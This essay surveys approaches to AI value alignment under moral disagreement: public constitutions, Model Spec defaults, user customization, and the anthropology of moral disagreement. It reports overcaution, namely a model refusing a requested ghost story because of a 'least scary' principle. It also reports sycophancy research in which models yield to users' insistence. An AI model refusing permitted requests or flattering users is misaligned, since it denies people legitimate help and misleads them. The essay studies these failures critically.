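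Participants used a modified version of Pol.is. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, some of them deliberately controversial. Each participant had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding any of their own. Altogether, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training on principles could not fulfil, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity.

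Next came selection. Software grouped the participants by how they had voted and found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement *s*, Huang and colleagues calculated what they call group-aware consensus:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

Each P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group would vote "agree". Because the formula multiplies the two, a statement that either group dislikes gets a low score, however popular it is with the other. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 55% of the smaller one agree with one statement, while 80% of both agree with another. The first has slightly more support overall, about 81% to 80%, but the second has a higher group-aware consensus score, 0.64 to 0.52.

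Neither would have made it into the constitution, since the cut-off was 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needed just over 85% of each to agree. This threshold is much stricter than a majority and gives the smaller group something close to a veto, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The organisers set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, not by applying a theory of consent. They chose 95 to match the constitution that Anthropic already used, so that the two documents would be comparable.

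Huang and colleagues left out two opposing statements because neither had consensus across the groups. One was that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Sorting by context would have involved working out where each statement applies.

They merged overlapping statements and reworded the rest as instructions for comparing responses, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles. About half its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution, but the public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

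Finally, Huang and colleagues used constitutional AI to train two models, one on each constitution. The data, settings and number of training steps were the same, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
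| Helpfulness, Elo score from human comparisons | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score from human comparisons | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

The public's principles did not make the model less capable, and bias fell most for disability, which fits the principles' emphasis on accessibility. The difference in harmlessness is only just statistically significant, and it isn't clear which model did better, because Huang and colleagues call the score "harmlessness" in their text but "harmfulness" in their table.

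A further test compared the models' answers with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The public model, trained on a constitution that Americans wrote, gave answers that were two to three percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the principles it learned about impartiality made it decline to give an opinion more often. That is not necessarily a failure, because people can want a chatbot to be more reserved than they are.

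None of these tests directly shows whether the model follows its constitution, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Some months later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. Even so, Collective Constitutional AI trained a model on what its participants produced, which MGE did not do.

### What the defaults are on contested questions

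OpenAI and Anthropic have settled on a similar default, which is to help people think about moral and political controversies without taking a side.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec repeatedly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date a recent update to August 18, 2026. The main changes they describe concern teenagers' relationships with chatbots, questions with false premises, and honesty about a model's limits, and they mention no change to the handling of moral controversy. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the defaults in the February 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both were user-level rules, so a user could ask for something different. Another guideline allowed any topic, within the limits OpenAI sets for safety.

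The first version, from May 2024, also had the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In OpenAI's example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the ideal response states the scientific consensus once and then leaves the user to their own beliefs. OpenAI asked for feedback on this rule in particular, because it raised the question of how far a model is responsible for not reinforcing misinformation.

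Anthropic published Claude's constitution in its current form in January 2026. According to Lawfare, it prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, so that Claude presents balanced perspectives without advocating one. Lawfare compares this with the political liberalism of John Rawls, the philosopher who looked for principles that all citizens could accept despite their different religions and philosophies of life.

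With defaults like these, the girl would probably get information, questions and a fair account of different views, but no verdict on whether abortion is wrong. This suits a company with customers on every side of the issue, and it respects her as the person who has to decide. But participants in the MGE trial judged that giving her a bulleted list of viewpoints was less wise than helping her find mentors or think critically, so a balanced default would need to offer more than a list.

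Reticence isn't neutral either. Lawfare points out that the constitution's core values include people's autonomy and right to self-determination, which treats the individual as the basic unit of moral concern, and questions how widely such a framework applies. Someone who believes that abortion is murder will not see a balanced reply about it as neutral, just as most people would object to a balanced reply about slavery. The developer has to make a moral judgment about which questions are contested enough for balance. One principle in the public constitution favours the response that least endorses torture, slavery or cruelty, and another favours the response that "most acknowledges more than one correct answer", but the constitution doesn't specify which questions have more than one.

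### How OpenAI handled disagreement in 2025

OpenAI's survey tested whether the public would endorse an existing default. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts where the right behaviour was debatable, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking.

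OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is encouraging, but it is an average over rankings of particular responses, not the share of people who endorse the Model Spec. It also depends on one model's interpretation of the document, which OpenAI acknowledges was probably influenced by the model's earlier training on human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore show only that a model trained on people's preferences can predict them.

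OpenAI treated two kinds of disagreement differently. Where participants broadly agreed with one another but not with the Model Spec, researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes for internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Reviewers also considered dangers that a participant looking at a single response would not see, such as whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. Such effects on other people are again a good reason not to simply adopt whatever participants prefer, but the review also left the final decision to OpenAI.

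OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. It recognised that these disagreements reveal "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone", and suggested that later work might define several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective. The survey therefore improved the single default on points where people already agreed, but offered no guidance on questions that divide the public, such as abortion.

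Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that ordinary training and testing hide such splits. Datasets often drop examples on which people disagree, and a good average score can conceal a response that consistently fails a minority. They wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement between affected groups, or missing information, and tested four models on them. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty well, and 27.2% did so at least partly. Some failures looked like good answers, including mainstream ones that merged different groups' positions into one.

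Bao and colleagues made up the prompts to illustrate a gap in testing, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often models fail in normal use. They also criticize the averaging of preferences, which a single default doesn't require. They want models to notice a conflict, ask for missing information and keep different positions distinct, and a developer could make all of that the default for everyone.

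### Principles too vague to disagree with

Klingefjord and colleagues' main objection to constitutions is that principles broad enough to win agreement are too vague to guide a model. Group-aware consensus makes this likely, because one group's dislike is enough to block a statement that rules something out. They cite "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" from the public constitution. Its other principles include choosing the response that is "most acceptable" and the one that is "most worthwhile".

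Some of their other examples are less fair. They list six comments that they say the process surfaced as shared values, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". But Huang and colleagues report that the statement about advice failed because too few people agreed with it, and being fun is not among the 75 principles. Only one of the six, about being unbiased and stating proven facts, clearly survived in some form. The selection removed odd statements better than the list suggests, though it let through several empty ones.

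A second part of the objection concerns priority. Many principles can apply to the same response, and a constitution in the form of a list does not settle which comes first. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate this with the conversation about the child who doesn't want to take Ritalin. When the parent said they were overwhelmed and saw no alternative, Claude 2.1 picked the principle of being "most supportive and encouraging of life, liberty, and personal security". It is hard to say what that implies for a tired parent and a bored child. (The principle comes from Anthropic's own constitution, so the vagueness here is not a result of public voting.)

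Huang and colleagues unintentionally provide a better example. One public principle reads "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked the public model for "a very scary story about death", it apologised and declined. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution, which has no such principle, began a story about a girl alone at home. The people who voted for the principle presumably didn't want a chatbot to frighten them, but probably few of them meant to forbid ghost stories. Here the principle was clear enough, but it lacked a context, and the model applied it where it made no sense.

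The developers of single defaults mostly accept the point. Huang and colleagues write that people may agree on a high-level principle but disagree about how to implement it, and that their constitution left trade-offs between principles to the model. OpenAI says the same of its much longer document. Its example is a rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which readers could interpret differently and so produce different rankings.

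Vague principles can still be useful. *C3AI* describes an earlier experiment by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make a model relatively harmless. More specific principles helped steer finer details of its behaviour. This suggests that a broad standard can prevent many bad answers to the girl, though it may not help much in choosing between acceptable ones.

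### What the Pol.is comparison can show

Klingefjord and colleagues support their objection with the two Pol.is deliberations that scored below MGE on legitimacy. One, about general rules for a chatbot, started from 25 of the statements Anthropic's organisers had used. The other, about the abortion request, started from the first 25 responses people typed in the MGE trial.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, which weakens it as evidence against a single default. The interview could explain MGE's higher scores by itself, and participants also judged different material. MGE participants evaluated values that an interviewer had helped them put into words. Pol.is participants evaluated starting statements about abortion, which were the kind of first reactions that the MGE interviewer questions people to get beyond. The Pol.is groups also had no equivalent of the question about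 whether a value's position was fair, since Pol.is does not place a person's contribution on a graph.

A cleaner experiment would keep the interviews, the cards and the stories, and change only the last step. Half of the participants would judge which of two values is wiser in a stated context, and the other half which is wiser in general. If the first group's graph led to better responses, or to results that more people accepted, the contexts would be the cause. Klingefjord and colleagues have not run this experiment.

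### A single standard that attends to circumstances

A single standard can include an instruction to attend to circumstances, which is the natural reply to the objection about vagueness. In an example from OpenAI's first Model Spec, a user who asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting should get a refusal, while a small shop owner who asks which methods thieves use should get a list. The model applies the same rule against promoting illegal activity to both users, but responds differently because of what each has said. By Harman's test, this is situation-dependence and involves no second morality.

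Developers can write circumstances into a standard in several ways. Anthropic's 2023 constitution instructed the model to avoid giving medical advice but allowed general questions about medicine. The public constitution favours asking for clarification when a question is unclear, which would be a sensible way to begin with the girl. The newer constitution relies more on explanation. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving away from training its model to follow a simple list. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes how the document explains the reasons behind its values to Claude. A model that understands why frightening people is usually bad should be able to work out that a request for a ghost story is different. Anthropic also provides for extra guidelines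 on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. These should never conflict with the constitution.

Klingefjord and colleagues consider this reply. A constitution could have a model judge its responses by a word like "wise", or even "context appropriate", and leave the details to what the model has already learned about people. "This could work!" they write, but they object that nobody could find out which values the model was using or make sure that they were the best ones, rather than average ones or ones skewed by its training data.

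OpenAI's experience shows that the first problem is real. To find out what the Model Spec implied for a given response, its researchers had to ask a model, and the answer could depend on which model they asked. MGE doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because a model that follows a moral graph still has to recognise that a user is "in distress" before it can look up the right value, and that recognition also depends on what the model has learned. The graph does record which value people judged wiser in a given context, so an auditor can check that part of the decision, but this advantage is more limited than Klingefjord and colleagues suggest.

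Their second problem is who supplies the judgment. Participants supply it in a moral graph, at least for the contexts they considered, while a short constitution that only says "be wise" leaves it to the model or its developer. A longer standard could leave less to them by including decisions on particular cases, and Huang and colleagues suggest involving the public in judging cases and arranging principles in levels from general to specific. But each added detail gives people something new to disagree about. Americans who accept that a chatbot should respect human autonomy may disagree about whether it should first suggest that the girl talk to her pastor.

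An instruction to attend to circumstances can justify giving a frightened fifteen-year-old and a married woman of thirty different replies. But it can't settle a disagreement between two people who picture the same fifteen-year-old and still want different replies. Whoever writes the standard then has to choose between them or leave the matter out, as Huang and colleagues did with the common good and individual liberty. If the standard omits it, the model will make the choice each time someone asks.

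## The case for letting each user choose

User customization lets the person asking make that choice. The girl in the abortion request could tell a chatbot to answer from within her church's teaching or to leave religion out, and the company behind the chatbot would not have to decide which was better.

A pregnant woman's decisions about her pregnancy are hers to make, and most of the personal decisions people take to a chatbot are also their own, such as whether to leave a marriage or how strictly to keep a fast. People can normally choose whom to consult about decisions they are entitled to make. A Catholic may go to a priest and an atheist to a secular counsellor, and few people would want the government to send both to the same adviser. A company that gives its chatbot one fixed moral outlook does something similar to everyone who relies on it for advice.

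Customization also means the company doesn't have to decide moral questions it has no special standing to answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if the company trained models to follow only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In the post's example, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company when a user requests one, without first asking for an ethical justification. A company can adopt this policy even if it believes selling tobacco is wrong, as long as it doubts that it is the right body to decide the matter for its users.

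People with unusual views have the most to gain from choosing their own settings, because they don't have to win a vote to do it. A group that makes up 5% of the population loses nearly every vote on which it disagrees with the rest, and even the group-aware consensus in Collective Constitutional AI protected only the two opinion groups that the software found. Bao and colleagues argue that training on pooled preferences drives a model towards "a synthetic center", and they cite research in which ChatGPT's cultural profile matched no real population. Such a model can favour norms of individual autonomy over collectivist ones when, for example, a user has to choose between family and career.

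### How a user's choice reaches the model

Customization requires what Sorensen, Moore and colleagues call "steerable pluralism" in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). They define a model as steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes if, given a query and an attribute from the set, its response faithfully reflects that attribute, meaning that it is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. Attributes include cultures, political philosophies and single values.

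Sorensen and colleagues contrast steerability with "Overton pluralism", in which a response covers every reasonable view, and "distributional pluralism", in which a model gives each answer about as often as some population would. Asked whether abortion is wrong, an Overton-pluralistic model would lay out the range of views, a distributionally pluralistic one would say yes about as often as the population does, and a steerable one would answer from the standpoint the user had picked. Sorensen and colleagues think steerability matters because a model that developers have trained too heavily towards one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. They cite studies in which language models skewed towards the perspectives of people who are male, White, American, liberal and wealthy.

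The simplest way to steer a model is to tell it what you want. ChatGPT lets users write custom instructions for later conversations, and its memory feature carries over information from earlier ones. Other methods change the model or its training. Sorensen and colleagues describe systems that learn a numerical profile of each user, and an added module that predicts a group's responses from a few examples. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as a form of steerable pluralism and lists personalized reward models as a method. These models score responses by the preferences of a particular user or group, whereas ordinary training uses one score for everybody.

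Developers can also steer at the level of a community or an organisation. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, a system by Feng and colleagues that combines a general model with models for particular communities. Another model merges their outputs into one answer that covers several perspectives, though a community's model could presumably also answer its members directly.

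Choosing the attribute is hard. Sorensen and colleagues point out that an ethical theory may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while the members of a population may disagree. "Christian" describes a population, and Christians disagree about abortion. A model steered by that word alone has to offer several answers or reduce a varied group to a stereotype, a risk that Sorensen and colleagues call "flattening". The girl would need to describe her convictions in more detail, but she may be asking for advice because she isn't sure what they are.

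It is also hard to tell whether a model has adopted a setting. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares models' decision processes with the policies of different organisations. In one domain, models gave about equally accurate outputs even though their processes matched a policy to very different degrees. An organisation that checked only the answers could therefore miss that a model was applying somebody else's priorities, and those priorities might show up later in an unusual case.

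*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* gives a further reason for doubt. The paper reports an experiment on nine leading models in three simulated jobs, each involving a dilemma. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak and has instructions to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that it should act immediately. The researchers worded each dilemma in five ways without changing anything morally relevant, set the stakes at five levels, and ran every combination 100 times. Rewording alone changed how often a model took the action in question by up to 99 percentage points. The experiment did not measure how well a model keeps to a value its user has chosen, but users who choose a value want it to hold however they phrase their questions.

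### OpenAI's broad bounds

In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), published less than three months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI proposed letting users choose their AI's values "within broad bounds". The company accepted that the AI would then give some responses that other people, and OpenAI itself, might strongly disagree with. It argued that making all the decisions itself, or trying to build "a single, monolithic AI system", would break its charter's promise to avoid undue concentration of power. OpenAI wanted society to set the bounds, with public input on both the bounds and the defaults.

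OpenAI still defends the principle. *The power of personalized AI* says that two people's customized versions of ChatGPT may respond very differently, and that this is "very much by design". But the rules have become more precise. OpenAI's March 2026 account of the Model Spec separates rules that nobody outside the company can change from defaults that users can override, and it divides the defaults by how easily they can be overridden.

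| Kind of rule | Example | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Refusing to help make a bomb | Nothing |
| User-level default | Truthfulness and objectivity | Override it, but only with an explicit instruction |
| Guideline-level default | Tone and style | Override it, or let the model infer a preference |

The explicit instruction is meant to stop a model from gradually adopting a user's opinions without anyone noticing. Under these rules, the girl's remark that she is a Christian might affect the tone of the reply, but the model would argue from her church's position only if she asked. If she is under 18, OpenAI's additional safeguards for minors also apply.

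Developers who build products on OpenAI's models have less authority than the company but more than the user. A church could offer its members a chatbot with the church's outlook, and a member could adjust it only as far as the church allowed. In practice, "user choice" can mean that an organisation chooses for its users.

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users still direct the model's work within limits that OpenAI and developers set, and a new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of a user's preferences. KIberblick's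 *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed rules on style so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. The article also quotes OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. (Mowshowitz is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

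### Planning for disagreement that lasts

OpenAI's argument for customization rests mainly on freedom and the dangers of concentrated power. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, start from moral disagreement. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They think much work on AI alignment relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can keep or replace, with each choice giving a consistent geometry that suits some surfaces and not others. Leibo and colleagues drop the axiom and ask what AI safety looks like if moral disagreement never ends.

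Leibo and colleagues give two reasons for this. The first is historical and psychological. They cite research in which deep disagreements persisted even when people had more education, information and time to think. People disagree, for example, about whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank, and each answer supports a different way of running an economy or a school. The second reason is practical. Trying to find and impose the one true set of values may become coercive, because it treats everyone who rejects them as mistaken. Leibo and colleagues accept that better information and discussion can settle some disputes. For disputes that come from incompatible worldviews, they would replace the question "How do we align AI with human values?" with "How can we live together?"

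Leibo and colleagues argue that an AI system should behave appropriately for its setting, as people do when they lower their voices in a library. It needs information about that setting, including the region, the social roles of the people involved and local holidays. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within the limits of the wider society. The systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval, and users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each have some authority over them. One company could still supply the underlying model and maintain basic safety rules, while others adapted it for their own purposes. Leibo and colleagues expect such systems to be more useful as well as fairer. They think chatbots are so bland because a model without information about whether it is being used in a library or a casino has to behave as if it were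 in the library.

All the evidence for lasting moral disagreement comes from people in ordinary conditions, so it cannot show that the disagreement is radical, meaning that it would persist even among ideal reasoners. This limit matters less to designers of AI systems than to philosophers, because a dispute that continues for another fifty years will outlast any chatbot now in use, even if ideal reasoners would eventually settle it.

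A more serious gap in the argument is that lasting disagreement doesn't by itself justify community customization. Leibo and colleagues credit traffic laws, courts and legislatures with keeping diverse societies together, and these mostly work by applying one rule to everybody. Drivers who disagree about the speed limit still have to follow the same one. Lasting disagreement is therefore a reason to have some arrangement for living together, but that could be either separate settings or a common rule that people accept because the procedure was fair. Separate settings are most attractive when a choice has little effect on anyone else.

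Some people also disagree with their own communities. If the girl's church has configured the chatbot she uses, customization has given authority to the church and left her with much less choice than she would have with her own settings. She may be writing to a chatbot because she can't discuss the pregnancy at church.

### Moral views about what other people may do

Many moral views are about how everyone should act, so a private setting can't satisfy the people who hold them. Someone who believes that abortion is murder doesn't want any chatbot to help arrange one, even if their own chatbot agrees with them. Someone who believes that every woman has a right to choose will object if the church's chatbot leaves out how to reach a clinic, whatever their own chatbot says.

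Leibo and colleagues recognise that a community's norms can affect outsiders. In their main example, a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They also mention environmental groups that lobby for laws binding on industries with other priorities, and indigenous communities that try to make outside developers negotiate under traditional land rules. They consider it legitimate for such groups to assert their norms, and look to negotiation, courts and legislatures to manage the resulting conflicts. This is a sensible way to handle the baker's case, but each community's freedom to set its own norms produced the conflict, and a shared institution resolves it with a decision that binds both sides.

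Defenders of customization have two good replies. First, customization is meant to settle who decides, not to satisfy everyone's view of what others should do. Freedom of religion doesn't satisfy people who think everyone should share their faith, yet many of them accept it because it protects them too. Second, the bounds on customization exist to protect third parties. OpenAI's hard rules cover serious physical harm and illegal activity, so no setting entitles a user to get help building a bomb.

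The second reply works only if people agree on who the third parties are. If a fetus has the moral status of a child, abortion harms a third party and belongs outside the bounds; otherwise, the decision is the girl's own. A company that lets her choose has not told her what to do, but it has taken a position on whether the fetus counts as a third party, and that may be the only part of the dispute that matters to an opponent of abortion.

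Customization thus still requires a moral judgment about which decisions belong to the user. Hardly anyone would dispute that users should decide how strictly to keep a fast, so the company doesn't need to take a position on fasting. But people disagree about whether abortion and eating meat are matters of individual choice, and the same judgment on that has to apply to everyone. OpenAI's 2023 proposal sensibly called for public decisions about the bounds of customization, but those decisions bring back the voting that customization was supposed to avoid.

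### When a model mirrors its user

OpenAI warned in 2023 that customization taken too far could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of truth or balance. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that sycophancy can make a model look pluralistic while removing disagreement from every conversation.

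Suppose 60% of users think abortion is permissible, 40% think it is wrong, and a chatbot agrees with whatever each of them says. Its answers overall exactly match the split among its users, so it passes a test of distributional pluralism, but it never gives any user a reason to reconsider. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish the pattern of answers across all users from the pattern a person gets after expressing a view. Most tests of pluralism examine only the pattern across all users.

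Ordinary training encourages mirroring. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters, and the reward models trained on their judgments, sometimes scored well-written agreement higher than a correct answer that contradicted the user. Training a model to earn high scores from them strengthens its tendency to agree. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite tests of personalized assistance in which sycophancy was one of the main failures across ten leading models, including cases where the user's circumstances made the recommendation harmful.

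Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that when a user makes a contested moral claim, a model should mark the limits of any view it expresses, point out where other reasonable views conflict with the user's, and change its position only for a reason, such as new evidence or a value nobody had considered. Their Pluralistic Repair Score distinguishes changes made for such reasons from giving in because the user insisted or seemed annoyed. They tried it on 198 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. Both models shifted readily towards the user's view on contested questions, and their revisions were of low quality.

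This evidence is modest. Vishwarupe and colleagues call it a small-scale illustration, and much newer models have replaced both of the ones they tested. Someone also had to decide which reasons counted as "principled", a difficulty they acknowledge. Finally, the models were showing a general tendency to go along with users, which is different from following a moral outlook that a user has deliberately chosen.

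Faithful steering can work against sycophancy. A Catholic who sets a chatbot to answer from Catholic teaching may hear that her plan is wrong by her own standards, while a sycophantic chatbot would approve of it. A user could also choose a setting that makes the chatbot raise objections. OpenAI requires an explicit instruction, which also helps because the user at least knows they have asked for a partial view.

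This defence is weaker when the model infers preferences from memory, because the user may never have chosen them. Edelman and colleagues note that after long conversations it is hard to separate what a user wanted from what the model suggested and the user accepted. Teng and colleagues found that short exchanges with a chatbot can shift people's moral values, which makes this problem worse. If the girl comes to share the chatbot's outlook over several weeks, and its memory records that outlook as hers, later replies will reinforce an opinion she partly got from the chatbot.

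### One model or many

The Meaning Alignment Institute, which designed MGE, wanted to avoid dividing users in this way and aimed for one model that Republicans, Democrats and people in other cultures could all consider wise. It hoped to prevent "a proliferation of models with different tunings and without morality", each competing for its owner in marketing and politics. The institute argued that many institutions depend on employees who sometimes refuse an order because it is wrong. If obedient AI systems replace those employees, nobody is left to refuse, and each owner's demands can push rivals into more aggressive tactics.

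This worry applies fully to models that do whatever their owners ask. It applies less to a single model that users can adjust within common limits, as in OpenAI's rules or Leibo and colleagues' proposal. Competition could still weaken those limits, because a company whose chatbot refuses less may attract more users. But a single wise model wouldn't prevent that either. A political campaign that found it too strict could switch to a competitor's more permissive model, unless the law or an agreement among developers held every model to similar limits.

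*Full-Stack Alignment*, the 2025 paper in which MGE's designers developed their ideas further, warns against seeing morality "as mere preference, subject to personalization by end users". Edelman and colleagues imagine a community divided over free speech. One side says that free speech helps people find the truth and govern themselves, and the other says that dignity and safety require limits on harmful speech. Each side has given a reason that the other can answer. If a system records only how each group ranks free speech against moderation, the dispute looks like a difference in taste. Edelman and colleagues add that such a system would record the rejection of slavery as just a change in preferences, with no sign that it was an improvement.

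The same footnote also warns against thinking that power conflict mainly determines morality and that deliberation plays little role. Leibo and colleagues come closer to this second danger, because they describe moral disagreement as something for societies to manage and expect less from argument, though they allow that better reasons can settle some disputes.

Letting people choose doesn't have to imply that morality is a matter of taste. A person can think a neighbour's moral views are badly wrong and still think the neighbour should be free to act on them. Settings could also preserve people's reasons. A developer could interview each user as MGE does, write a values card, and use the card to guide only that user's chatbot. The girl's setting would then contain much more than the word "Christian".

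However, customization would leave out the arrows between values. Nobody would ask her whether someone else's value was wiser than her own, or show her value to other people who might learn from it. MGE participants didn't argue with one another either, but they did have to consider how a person might move from one value to another. Customization makes that step optional, and the people who most need to hear another view may be the least likely to seek one out.

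Customization can also be combined with a shared model. Bao and colleagues list personalization as one response to stable moral disagreement, along with presenting several positions and involving the affected people in the decision. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest personalized models for some of the conflicts that their graph cannot rank. They differ from advocates of customization mainly in how long they would look for a value that both sides consider wiser before letting each side keep its own.

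## How much moral disagreement is a difference of circumstances?

Sorting values by context works best when two people share a value but have different situations in mind, so how much moral disagreement it can settle depends on how much is of this kind. Klingefjord and colleagues call differences in people's contexts "a big source" of disagreement about values, but they support this with examples, such as the city dweller and the family of twelve, rather than measurements. Anthropologists and psychologists have gathered some evidence on how much disagreement these differences explain.

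Philosophers have made a similar claim about whole cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who all want to promote human welfare but do so differently because their circumstances differ or because they hold different beliefs about the same circumstances. Religious beliefs can also divide people who share a value. One participant in the MGE trial opened by saying that the baby "feels pain and has a soul" and that an abortion would be murder. Someone who rejects this verdict may agree about murder and disagree only about whether a fetus feels pain or has a soul. But both sides of almost any dispute accept some vague value, such as welfare. As the Encyclopedia points out, the shared value has to be the best explanation of the dispute, not just a possible one.

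The philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued in 1977 that there are no objective moral facts, doubted that such explanations account for much moral disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he accepted that people could derive opposite verdicts on polygamy from one basic principle. But he thought that people often react directly to an act instead of deriving a verdict from principles, and that people with another way of life react differently. On this view, circumstances cause values to differ, since growing up in a monogamous society leads people to approve of monogamy. But two people with different upbringings may still disagree about exactly the same marriage.

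### The Hopi and the American South

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, looked for a moral disagreement that no difference in factual beliefs could explain. Anthropologists' reports seldom made clear whether a people's moral views rested on unusual beliefs about the facts, so he interviewed Hopi people in the American Southwest himself for a study published in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes one of his examples. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and one informant told Brandt that nobody objected. The Hopi he interviewed did not believe that animals are insensitive to pain or that they are rewarded in an afterlife for suffering. Brandt concluded that Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

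The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects that practices and statements get their meaning from the culture around them, so an outsider can't be sure that people from two cultures are judging the same thing. If she is right, the Hopi case might be a difference of situation after all. But if outsiders can't tell what people in another culture are judging, they also can't show that the two cultures share a value. Brandt's conclusion is also open to doubt because it depends on his having thought of every belief that might explain the practice.

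The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen found a difference within the United States. They argue that what anthropologists call a culture of honour persists among white people in the South. In such a culture, a man who ignores an insult looks weak, so he has to answer it, with violence if necessary. They trace this culture to settlers from herding regions of Britain, where thieves could easily take animals, the state gave little protection, and a reputation for toughness was useful.

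In one experiment, they wrote to hundreds of employers, posing as a hardworking 27-year-old with a single criminal conviction. In one version of the letter, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In the other, he had stolen a car when he needed money for his family. Among the 112 replies they assessed, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic about the killing than northern ones, but the two groups did not differ about the theft. One southern employer wrote that "anyone could probably be in the situation you were in".

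In another experiment, a man working for the researchers bumped into white male students in a corridor and called each of them an "asshole". Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85% in the saliva of insulted southerners, compared with about 40% in southerners who were not insulted. In northerners, it rose by about 35% to 40% whether or not they were insulted. The insult evidently affected southerners in ways that a survey of their opinions would not capture.

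The letters come close to holding the situation constant, because employers in both regions read about the same fight. The car theft is a useful control because it shows that southern employers weren't simply kinder to everyone with a conviction. Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that southerners learned this value in circumstances where it worked. That may well be true of their ancestors, but the value remains even though herding has almost disappeared from the South and police are widely available. A designer who attached the context "where the law gives no protection" would be recording the value's history rather than its current use, since the southern employers applied it to a fight in a modern bar.

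Philosophers dispute whether this disagreement is radical. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that it could well survive ideal conditions. Northerners and southerners can agree on all the facts of the fight. Southerners also seem willing to excuse anyone in the applicant's position, so they are not favouring themselves. There is no evidence that they reason worse than northerners. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser reply that the two regions differ only in how strongly they disapprove of such violence, and they don't consider that a real moral disagreement. Their reply fits the letters, since an employer can be sympathetic and still think the killing was wrong. It fits Nisbett and Cohen's surveys less well, because white southerners were more likely to say that a man who failed to respond violently to certain affronts was "not much of a man", condemning restraint that others would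 praise.

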